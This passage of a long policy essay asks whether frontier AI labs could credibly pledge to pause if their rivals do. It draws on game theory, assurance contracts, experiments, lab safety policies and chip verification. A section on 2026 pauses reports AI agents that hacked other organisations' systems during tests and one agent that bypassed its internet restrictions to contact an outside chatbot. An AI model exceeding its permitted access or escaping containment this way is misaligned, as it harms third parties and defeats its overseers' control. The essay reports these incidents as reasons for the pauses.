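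*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a simpler program. With some small probability, it cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and does the same. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a copy that cooperates without simulating anything. The chain ends there, and every program back up the chain cooperates too.

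Kalai and colleagues proved the most general result of this kind. They showed that any two-player game has a set of voluntary commitments that can produce every outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. The same method extends to more players. These outcomes include bad ones as well as good ones, so the result shows that a joint pause is possible but not whether the labs would reach it. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their commitments are mathematical constructions that may not be natural in real life.

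This shows that conditional promises can make sense, but unlike chief executives, the programs can inspect each other completely and can't depart from their code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) suggests that the model could also apply to institutions that are transparent to one another. Frontier labs are far from that transparent, since they guard their training plans closely.

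### Getting labs to sign

People can fail to sign even a well-drafted assurance contract. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains why using the example of a town that must build a dike before a river floods. If everyone helps, each person gains 900. A person who stays at home while the others build it gains 950, and a person who works alone loses 100 because a dike built by one person is too low to be useful. As a result, nobody works and the town floods.

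The mayor then announces that building will begin only if everyone agrees to help, so nobody can waste effort or get a dike without helping. Everyone agreeing is now stable, but so is everyone refusing, because a person who expects a neighbour to refuse gains nothing by agreeing and may not bother to walk to the town hall. Signing has the same two stable outcomes as pausing did in the algebra. The trigger stops the labs from waiting for one another to pause, but they may still wait for one another to sign.

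Tabarrok's remedy, the dominant assurance contract, pays people who signed if the contract fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a donor who agrees to pay $80 towards something worth $100 to him. If enough others sign, he gains $20. If they don't, he keeps his $80 and collects a bonus. When the contract needs everyone's signature, signing is the better choice whatever he expects the others to do, so the contract no longer fails just because each person expects the others to refuse.

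In the two-lab example, a lab that signs gets 3 if its rival signs and 1 if it doesn't, while a lab that refuses gets 1 either way. Signing is at least as good as refusing, so in theory even a tiny bonus for signing would make it the better choice whatever the rival does. In practice, the bonus would have to outweigh the legal fees and investor worries that come with signing. For a company of Google's size, that might take a great deal of money, and it isn't obvious who would offer it. Public credit for signing might provide some of the same incentive for less money.

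A more serious difficulty is that nobody outside the labs knows how much each one values a joint pause. In one of Tabarrok's cases, where people's private valuations are spread evenly over a range and the group is large, the contract succeeds only about half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts can't raise much money in most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the result above some minimum. A lab that didn't want a pause might even sign to collect the bonus, hoping that xAI would refuse.

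The idea has some experimental support. In *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tabarrok reports that he and two colleagues tested refund bonuses in the laboratory and that "they work".

### What people do in experiments

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) reports the experiment closest to the labs' situation, a test of conditional promises. It put 195 people into groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, a player received 10 points and could keep them or put them into a common project. Each contribution paid 6 points to each of the five players, so a contributor lost 4 points on his own contribution. If everyone contributed, each player finished the round with 30 points rather than the 10 they would have had if no one did.

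In some groups, players could only choose whether to contribute. In the others, each player could make a conditional offer, such as "contribute only if at least three others do". A computer then found the largest set of contributors that met everyone's conditions. If all five players offered to contribute only if the other four did, their conditions would be met whether everyone contributed or no one did, so the computer would have everyone contribute.

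| Contribution rate, last ten rounds | Conditional offers | Simple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits, and everyone knows it | 93% | 60% |
| Some players don't benefit, and nobody knows who | 81% | 53% |

In the second row, each player had a 20% chance of gaining nothing from the project, and the rates cover only the players who did gain. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant in both rows. The published version of the study, *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), also reports significantly higher contributions with conditional offers.

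This is good evidence that ordinary people understand conditional offers and use them to cooperate. It is weaker evidence about labs, because the computer did the hardest parts. It always picked the more cooperative outcome, and it collected the contributions automatically, so nobody could back out of an offer. The players also needed practice. When everyone benefited, the two methods gave similar results in the early rounds and differed only later. Labs can't count on getting 20 attempts. When some players didn't benefit, contributions fell sharply at the end, partly because some players tried to free-ride, which lowered contributions across their whole group.

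A climate policy experiment comes closer to what Trazzi asked of Hassabis, because it tested a conditional promise by one leader. Under the 2015 Paris agreement, each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and can make part of it conditional on what others do. Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate leadership by conditional commitments*, modelled this with groups of one leader and three followers. They varied how credible the leader's promise was and how much keeping it would affect the followers. Both factors could raise contributions, but they found a significant effect only when the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains.

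That condition could be awkward for a lab in the lead. If a pause froze every lab at its current level, the company with the best model would keep its advantage and sell that model for as long as the pause lasted. Rivals might well see its pledge as a bid to lock in first place. A promise might persuade them more if it came from a lab that was slightly behind, or from a leader that offered to share something.

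Conditional promises can also win support at home. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, conclude that conditional climate pledges are better at winning domestic support for climate policy than at producing more ambitious deals between countries. A chief executive might similarly make a conditional pledge mainly to please worried employees, with little effect on rival labs.

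### Every lab or most of them

A condition that covers every major rival is hard to meet. If a lab has six rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of pausing, the chance that all six pause is only about 26%. So the lab would probably never have to act on its promise, even though each rival was likely to pause.

But the labs' decisions are not independent. A conditional pledge is meant to make each lab's decision depend on the others', and the labs also respond to the same events, such as a serious accident or pressure from Washington. For example, there might be an even chance of a public scare that makes each rival 98% likely to pause, compared with 62% without it. Each rival is still 80% likely to pause overall, but the chance that all six do so rises to about 47%. If the rivals always moved together, it would be 80%.

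One lab's pause can also make another's less likely. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains most from racing when everyone else has paused, so a lab that expects the other five to pause might be tempted to continue. If there were always at least one holdout, the chance of a complete pause would be zero, even with each lab 80% likely to pause. The 80% figure alone is compatible with any chance of a complete pause from 0 to 80%, and the 26% is useful mainly as a warning that a complete pause can be unlikely even when each lab is willing.

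A lower threshold makes a pause much easier to trigger. These figures assume independence again, so they are only a rough guide.

| Rivals that must pause | Chance |
|---|---|
| All six | 26% |
| At least five | 66% |
| At least four | 90% |

Requiring fewer than all the other labs to pause also changes which outcomes are possible. Suppose six of seven labs each promise to pause if at least five others do, and the seventh refuses outright. The six can still pause together, because each has five others pausing with it. Under the unanimous rule, the single refusal would have released them all. But the six would also keep their promises if no lab paused, so they would still need signatures or a date to get started.

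The drawback of a lower threshold is that each lab would like to be the one left out. Tabarrok shows that when a contract needs fewer signatures than there are people, exactly the required number sign and the rest benefit without contributing. With seven labs and a threshold of six, any lab could be the holdout, and each has a reason to let the others sign.

A holdout is also more dangerous here than in Tabarrok's town, where the dike still stands if one neighbour won't dig. A lab that won't pause can build the system that the others stopped building. A threshold below unanimity therefore makes sense only if the likely holdout is far behind, or if someone can restrain it by other means, such as a government cutting off its supply of chips. If the leading labs can agree on a short list of companies that could overtake them during the planned pause, they can make the pause conditional on all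 of those companies joining and ignore the rest.

### A pledge for researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, applies the threshold idea to individual employees. It proposes a pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab sign. The post leaves N and K open and tentatively lists seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories wouldn't have to resign. They could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything but safety research.

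Under the proposal, organisers would first survey lab employees to see whether any version of the pledge appealed to them. If one did, they would build a website where employees signed with their real names and proved where they worked. The names would stay secret unless the pledge was triggered, but the site would publish a running count for each lab, with the labs' names disguised. The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to stop work on "mirror life" because they feared it could be catastrophic.

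This design deals with several of the problems above. It takes effect once enough researchers have signed, so no researcher has to stop first. The running count shows how close the pledge is to taking effect, which should reduce the pessimism that keeps people from signing assurance contracts. Secrecy reduces the harm to signers if the pledge fails. And researchers could make the promise without waiting for their chief executives to agree.

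But every lab on the list has to reach the threshold separately. If 500 people signed at OpenAI and N − 1 signed at DeepSeek, nobody would stop. The post's author asks whether the pledge could work without Chinese researchers, who might face consequences much worse than losing their jobs. Researchers in the United States would run risks too, since an employee dismissed while on an H-1B work visa would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The author admits having no real way to check where people work without alerting their employers. The author also wants signatories to be able to withdraw, and many might do so as the trigger came near.

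The post claims that the pledge would be useful even if it failed, because failure would be evidence against letting the industry regulate itself. But if few researchers took the pledge, labs could just as easily present that as proof that their researchers weren't worried. One commenter suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, so a walkout would slow the labs less than the author hopes. He also estimated that the labs he considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leader, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part.

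## Whether a lab chief could bind the company to such a promise

A chief executive can break a conditional pledge, whereas the programs in Tennenholtz's game can't deviate from their code. A rival deciding whether to rely on the pledge would therefore want to know whether the executive had the authority to make it, whether breaking it would have consequences for the company, and whether the company had kept its earlier promises.

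### Who can order a pause

Any lab chief can probably postpone a training run for a few weeks on his own authority. A pause of a year or two would change what the company is worth, so he would need the support of his board, which could otherwise replace him and end the pause.

Hassabis is in the weakest position. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, whose chief executive is Sundar Pichai and whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control most of the votes. Alphabet pays for the chips that train Gemini and builds the model into Search and its other products. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. If Hassabis promised to halt frontier development, he would be making a promise about Alphabet's money and products. He could argue for a pause inside the company and resign if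 Alphabet refused, which would embarrass it, but a pledge that Pichai also signed would be worth much more.

Amodei runs a whole company, Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, which gives them some legal cover for an expensive pause. Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect a majority of its directors. Under the company's current rules, Amodei and a colleague called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in most cases on whether to develop or deploy a model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so the company now has public shareholders too.

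OpenAI, which has been preparing its own share offering, is also a public benefit corporation, and a non-profit foundation appoints its directors. When it adopted this structure in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. In principle, that makes a safety pause easier to defend at OpenAI than at Alphabet. But Altman can't count on his directors' support, since an earlier board dismissed him in November 2023. Musk has the firmest control of his company, so he could probably order a pause most easily.

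Amodei and Altman could plausibly get a pledge adopted as company policy, while Hassabis would need permission from his superiors. Even if a company adopted the pledge, a later board could normally reverse it.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk first published in September 2023, is the closest any frontier lab has come to promising a pause in writing. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's explanation that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they are about to reach a level before its safeguards are ready.

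This promise of a unilateral pause had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces the clause's history. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, was much more permissive. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore "conditional in principle", although the condition was in a footnote and many readers missed it.

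Anthropic also changed the safeguards themselves. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a revision of 14 May 2025 removed sophisticated insiders, meaning employees capable of stealing a model, from the threats that its third safety level had to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would add little. That may well be right, but it is a little worrying that Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it put the level's protections into effect.

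### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the promise to pause. It justified the change by arguing that if one lab paused alone, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It called this a collective action problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

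The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it calls "not hard commitments". More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models, are now only recommendations to the industry. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the Roadmap's October edition sets a date for a policy framework on how fast to build AI. Because that date is a Roadmap goal, Anthropic can miss it without breaking a binding promise.

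Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave a much fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that the old promise was making the company's safety work worse. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause, perhaps for years, because nobody knew how to build the required safeguards in time. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. He doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself.

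He also describes a "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer show that a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous. Anthropic entered it in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that its models gave little help to people trying to build certain weapons. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects labs to remain in this zone for a long time. He thinks that if Anthropic paused alone while in this zone, it would "look deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

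This is a strong argument against the old promise if he is right about how outsiders would react. A company that must stop when it finds its own model dangerous has a reason to avoid that finding. Trazzi's pledge doesn't have this defect, because no lab would have to declare its own model dangerous.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the RSP and had always warned that it might if others didn't adopt similar commitments. He admits that people easily got the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast", and he holds Anthropic responsible for that.

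Critics think this understates what happened. One commenter on his post recalls Anthropic employees telling him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind the company in this way. He compares Anthropic to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy a week later and shares them. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom the commenter had quoted, replied that he had only been explaining when the policy required a pause, which was clear from its text, and that Anthropic had since changed the text. But the wording of a policy that a company can rewrite only partly answers the question of whether the company will really pause.

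Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to act on the old policy. He still concludes that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and made later coordination between labs harder. Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first but changed their minds. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas an admission of high risk in a Risk Report that also justifies release will attract much less attention.

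The other labs' records are no better. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025 in a post, co-written by Hassabis, that mentioned global competition for leadership in AI. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible never received close to that amount.

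These cases suggest that a lab will drop a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, particularly if rivals have made no such promise. They are weaker evidence about a conditional pledge, because Anthropic's complaint was that it would be stopping alone, and a conditional pledge wouldn't require that. But Karnofsky has another objection, which would apply even if every rival had stopped. He thinks companies are bad at predicting which commitments will prove wise, and he wants "fewer commitments" whose consequences they don't understand. A lab chief who agreed with him would be reluctant to sign any firm pledge.

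### What Appendix A requires

Anthropic didn't abandon conditional promises altogether. The RSP contains what it calls competitor-contingent commitments, which are meant for situations in which Anthropic can be confident that the other relevant developers are following its recommendations for the industry. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, they occupy a single table in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", near the end of the document. Anthropic accepts the following duties:

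- **If it is in the lead:** Anthropic has built a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- **If its competitors are careful:** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and will delay as needed until it can.
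- **If a competitor has a better safeguard:** Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival has made a significant improvement that it could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Only the first two can lead to a pause, and both depend on the phrase "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean at most five times the cost of the people. It also qualifies if AI progress reaches twice its usual speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year's progress is equivalent to making models 9 times larger, a year at double speed would be equivalent to making them 81 (9 × 9) times larger.

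This is a very high bar, and Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, a constant or slowing rate of progress wouldn't meet the second test, even if AI was making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. These revisions may have been sensible, but they changed when Anthropic would owe anyone a pause, and Anthropic made them without a rival's consent.

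The six elements of a complete pledge give a way to compare the appendix with what the protesters wanted.

| Element | Conditional pledge | Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Development of frontier models | Development and deployment, "as needed" |
| Trigger | The other major labs pause | Anthropic has a clear lead, or its closest competitors can all show that risk is contained |
| Which labs count | Every other major lab | Those that have a highly capable model or soon will |
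| Proof | Rivals must stop "credibly"; independent auditors in one version | "Clear" or "strong" evidence, as judged by Anthropic |
| How long | Unspecified | Until Anthropic has a strong safety argument, matches its competitors, or loses its lead |
| Firmness | A public commitment by the chief executive | "We will delay", in a policy that the board can change |

The largest difference is in what triggers a pause. If every other lab stopped training tomorrow and proved it, the protesters' pledge would require Anthropic to stop too, whereas Appendix A would let it keep training until it was about to build a highly capable model. If no competitor had such a model by then, the rivals' pause would be excellent evidence that none soon would, so Anthropic would count as the leader. It would then have to make a strong argument that its model was safe, and if it was satisfied with its own argument,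 it could continue while the other labs remained paused.

The result is less clear if a rival had built a highly capable model before stopping. Anthropic would then have to match its competitors' "overall risk reduction posture". One could argue that the only way to match a competitor that has stopped is to stop too, but Anthropic would decide whether to accept that reading.

Appendix A is more demanding than Trazzi's pledge in one respect, because it might require a lab with a large enough lead to delay while its rivals were still training, which the pledge would never do. But Anthropic would have no duty to delay under the appendix if even one careless competitor was close behind, which is when the race is most dangerous. A conditional pledge would likewise release every lab if one held out.

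Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the policy, and the company's own Responsible Scaling Officer interprets it. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks only whether the company followed its procedures. Amodei and the officer can propose a change, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect, so a rival that had paused in reliance on Appendix A might get no warning.

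Karnofsky describes these commitments as an attempt "to signal intentions rather than ambitiously or robustly solve a coordination problem", and says that solving one would take a different sort of mechanism. He points out that labs know little about one another's safeguards or the models their rivals use internally, so a stricter promise could force Anthropic into an expensive pause that nobody thought was a good idea. He also doubts that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. (That behavior is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, so his point is presumably that these companies wouldn't want a joint pause either.) He says he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. That is close to what Trazzi wanted, but Karnofsky was expressing his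 own preference and explicitly not speaking for the company.

### Promises at OpenAI and Google that depend on rivals

OpenAI made a conditional promise in its Charter of April 2018. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

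This clause would apply when a rival was about to win, whereas the pause the protesters want would apply once rivals had stopped. Under the clause, OpenAI's researchers would help the leading project build AGI. That would end the race between the two companies and might leave more time for safety, but the work would continue and could even go faster. The clause therefore doesn't prove, as people sometimes claim, that OpenAI has already agreed to stop.

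One attraction of the clause is that it would require OpenAI to act without waiting for every other lab. But OpenAI would first have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead of it and trustworthy, and Altman would have little incentive to conclude that about Anthropic or Google. OpenAI has never invoked the clause.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks also take account of what competitors do, though mostly as a reason to do less. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether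 other organisations adopted similar ones, because some safeguards do society little good unless every lab has them.

Both clauses let a lab lower its standards if a rival is careless, but neither requires a lab to stop if its rivals stop. Anthropic's old escape clause worked the same way. Williams and Freund observe that the company used to start from high standards that it could lower if others didn't match them, and now starts from lower standards that it will raise if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Appendix A is therefore the closest thing to the protesters' pledge in any of the three companies' policies, despite its gaps.

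### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training without waiting for anyone else. The first pauses followed incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI gave its account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal such a pause.

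| Announced | Lab | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, in the riskier environments | Several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
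| 30 November | Anthropic | Training of its next-generation model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September pause was the widest. An agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused its other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

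Reporters described Anthropic's November decision differently. Nolan writes that Amodei had pushed back the training of the next model, though her headline refers to its release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A delay in training would be the greater sacrifice.

These pauses disprove the crudest version of the labs' argument, that no company can stop even briefly while its rivals continue. Investors evidently didn't panic at the mention of a pause, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had been circulating that weekend.

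They are much weaker evidence that a lab would keep a conditional pledge. Most were partial and lasted only weeks, so the companies risked little of their position. The earlier ones also protected the labs, because a company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem. Amodei said no incident had prompted the November delay, which makes it better evidence of willingness to give something up for safety. But the same week, he called a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

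Another detail from November gives a rough idea of how much rivals' conduct matters to Anthropic. Amodei wants AI companies to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own. The difference may partly reflect caution about an untested rule, but it also fits a company that would wait longer if its competitors had to do the same.

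The timing of the August announcements would also have made a conditional pledge hard to keep. Anthropic disclosed its pause only after it had been under way for weeks, so a competitor that had promised to stop when Anthropic did couldn't have known that Anthropic had stopped.

### What would make a broken pledge expensive

In the earlier example with two labs, a lab that has promised to pause gets 3 if both pause and 4 if it secretly resumes while the other stays paused. If the penalty for breaking the promise is c, keeping the promise is better when 3 is greater than 4 − c, so c must be greater than 1. If the lab has only a probability q of being caught, q × c must be greater than 1. With an even chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 2, twice the gain from cheating. A promise with no penalty for breaking it is what game theorists call cheap talk.

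In the real case, a lab that raced ahead alone might come to dominate the industry, so the sums at stake are enormous. Bad publicity is unlikely to be enough of a penalty. Anthropic drew plenty of criticism for dropping its pause commitment in February 2026, and nine months later it completed what Nolan calls a "blockbuster" share offering.

A lab's staff could hurt it more for breaking a promise. Labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, and Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. If a lab broke a pledge that had attracted staff, some of them might leave for a competitor. Staff are also well placed to notice a broken pledge. Under the RSP, at least 200 employees see each Risk Report unredacted, staff can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns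 in public.

But employees don't always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Many employees also own shares, so a long pause could cost them a lot of money. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. Their opposition doesn't seem to have stopped the company from doing anything, though it may have contributed to the November delay.

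A regulator could penalize a lab for breaking its pledge. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a lab put a conditional pledge in that framework, breaking it would be illegal. The fine would be trivial for a company of this size, but a finding that it had broken the law might not be. Anthropic keeps its legally required framework separate from its RSP, so a breach of the RSP's Appendix A probably wouldn't violate the statute. The US Federal Trade Commission has also punished companies for deceiving consumers by breaking privacy promises. It might conceivably treat a broken pause pledge the same way, but it would have to show that the pledge had misled customers about something that mattered to them.

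Ordinary liability law is less useful here because it compensates people for harm, so a lab that secretly resumed training and hurt nobody would owe nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care and should also be regulated. Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough. If an accident followed, the victims' lawyers could still use the broken pledge as evidence that the lab had known of the danger.

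A company could also write the pledge into its corporate charter, the founding document defining its powers and purpose. Under Delaware law, changing a charter normally takes a vote of the shareholders as well as the board, so a new chief executive couldn't drop the pledge alone. More simply, Amodei could amend the RSP to require the Trust's consent and, say, 90 days' public notice before Anthropic could weaken a pause commitment. The notice wouldn't stop Anthropic from leaving the pause, but it would give a rival that had paused three months to react, which would remove much of the advantage of leaving first.

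A contract between the labs would probably be the strongest of these devices. Each lab could deposit a large sum with an independent body and lose it if it resumed training early. The penalty would be automatic, and a lab that refused to put down a deposit would reveal something about its intentions. The main obstacle is competition law, since companies that agree to hold back their products risk prosecution as a cartel. Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust as a problem their own pausing scheme would have to overcome. A government could grant an exemption or order the pause itself. Either way, someone would have to establish that a lab had resumed training before it lost its deposit.

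## How labs would know that their rivals had stopped

A lab that pledges to pause once its rivals have paused needs a way to find out whether they have. If it stops while a rival secretly keeps training, it falls behind. It may also doubt a rival that has stopped and keep training, which gives that rival good reason to start again. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the labs therefore want a neutral, government-backed check that a slowdown is happening.

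### The Anthropic Institute's list of difficulties

In *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Anthropic's research institute published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark expect a pause to be harder to police than arms control. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Their inputs are general-purpose, so buying chips or electricity doesn't prove that a lab is still training. Labs would also have a huge incentive to continue in secret, because one that trains while the others pause might take the lead. Someone would also have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

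Favaro and Clark don't think any of this is impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union managed something similar under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. But such arrangements took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark don't think the world has that long.

A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that, like silos, satellites can easily photograph. But a photograph can't show whether those chips are training Claude's successor or answering questions from Claude's customers, and the protesters' proposal would let labs keep serving customers during the pause.

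Much of the technical work on verification assumes a tougher opponent than a lab. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) considers states that might spend billions of dollars on defeating inspectors. A company would have to hide its cheating from its own staff, suppliers and government as well as its rivals. Methods too weak for a treaty between hostile states might therefore be good enough for a pledge among companies.

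### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into tracking new chips, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and checking that declared chips are not used for anything forbidden.

A registry would record each new chip from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible now because so few companies make the essential parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. But the registry is still a proposal, and it would miss many chips that manufacturers have already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of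 the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can help find data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre that draws 10 megawatts (MW) needs cooling towers or large water chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. That much power can run about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. In a 2025 test, one classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it. This is a single small study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

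Anyone can already use satellite images, because they don't require the site owner's permission. Electricity records are less helpful on their own, since a steady 10 MW load could equally come from a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter or a large hospital campus. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out an undiscovered cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one near 100,000 would be hard to conceal.

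### Thresholds for training compute

A rule could also require labs to report training runs above a certain size, or forbid such runs. Size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. European Union law already requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed treaties that would ban runs above a fixed limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

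Reporting is easy to introduce, but on its own it works only if developers are honest. Its value depends on whether someone could exceed the limit at an undiscovered site. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, and a well-run lab gets perhaps 40% of that in training, which gives the following rough times.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Power | What an outsider would see | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
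|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large industrial site | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 8 years | 800 years |

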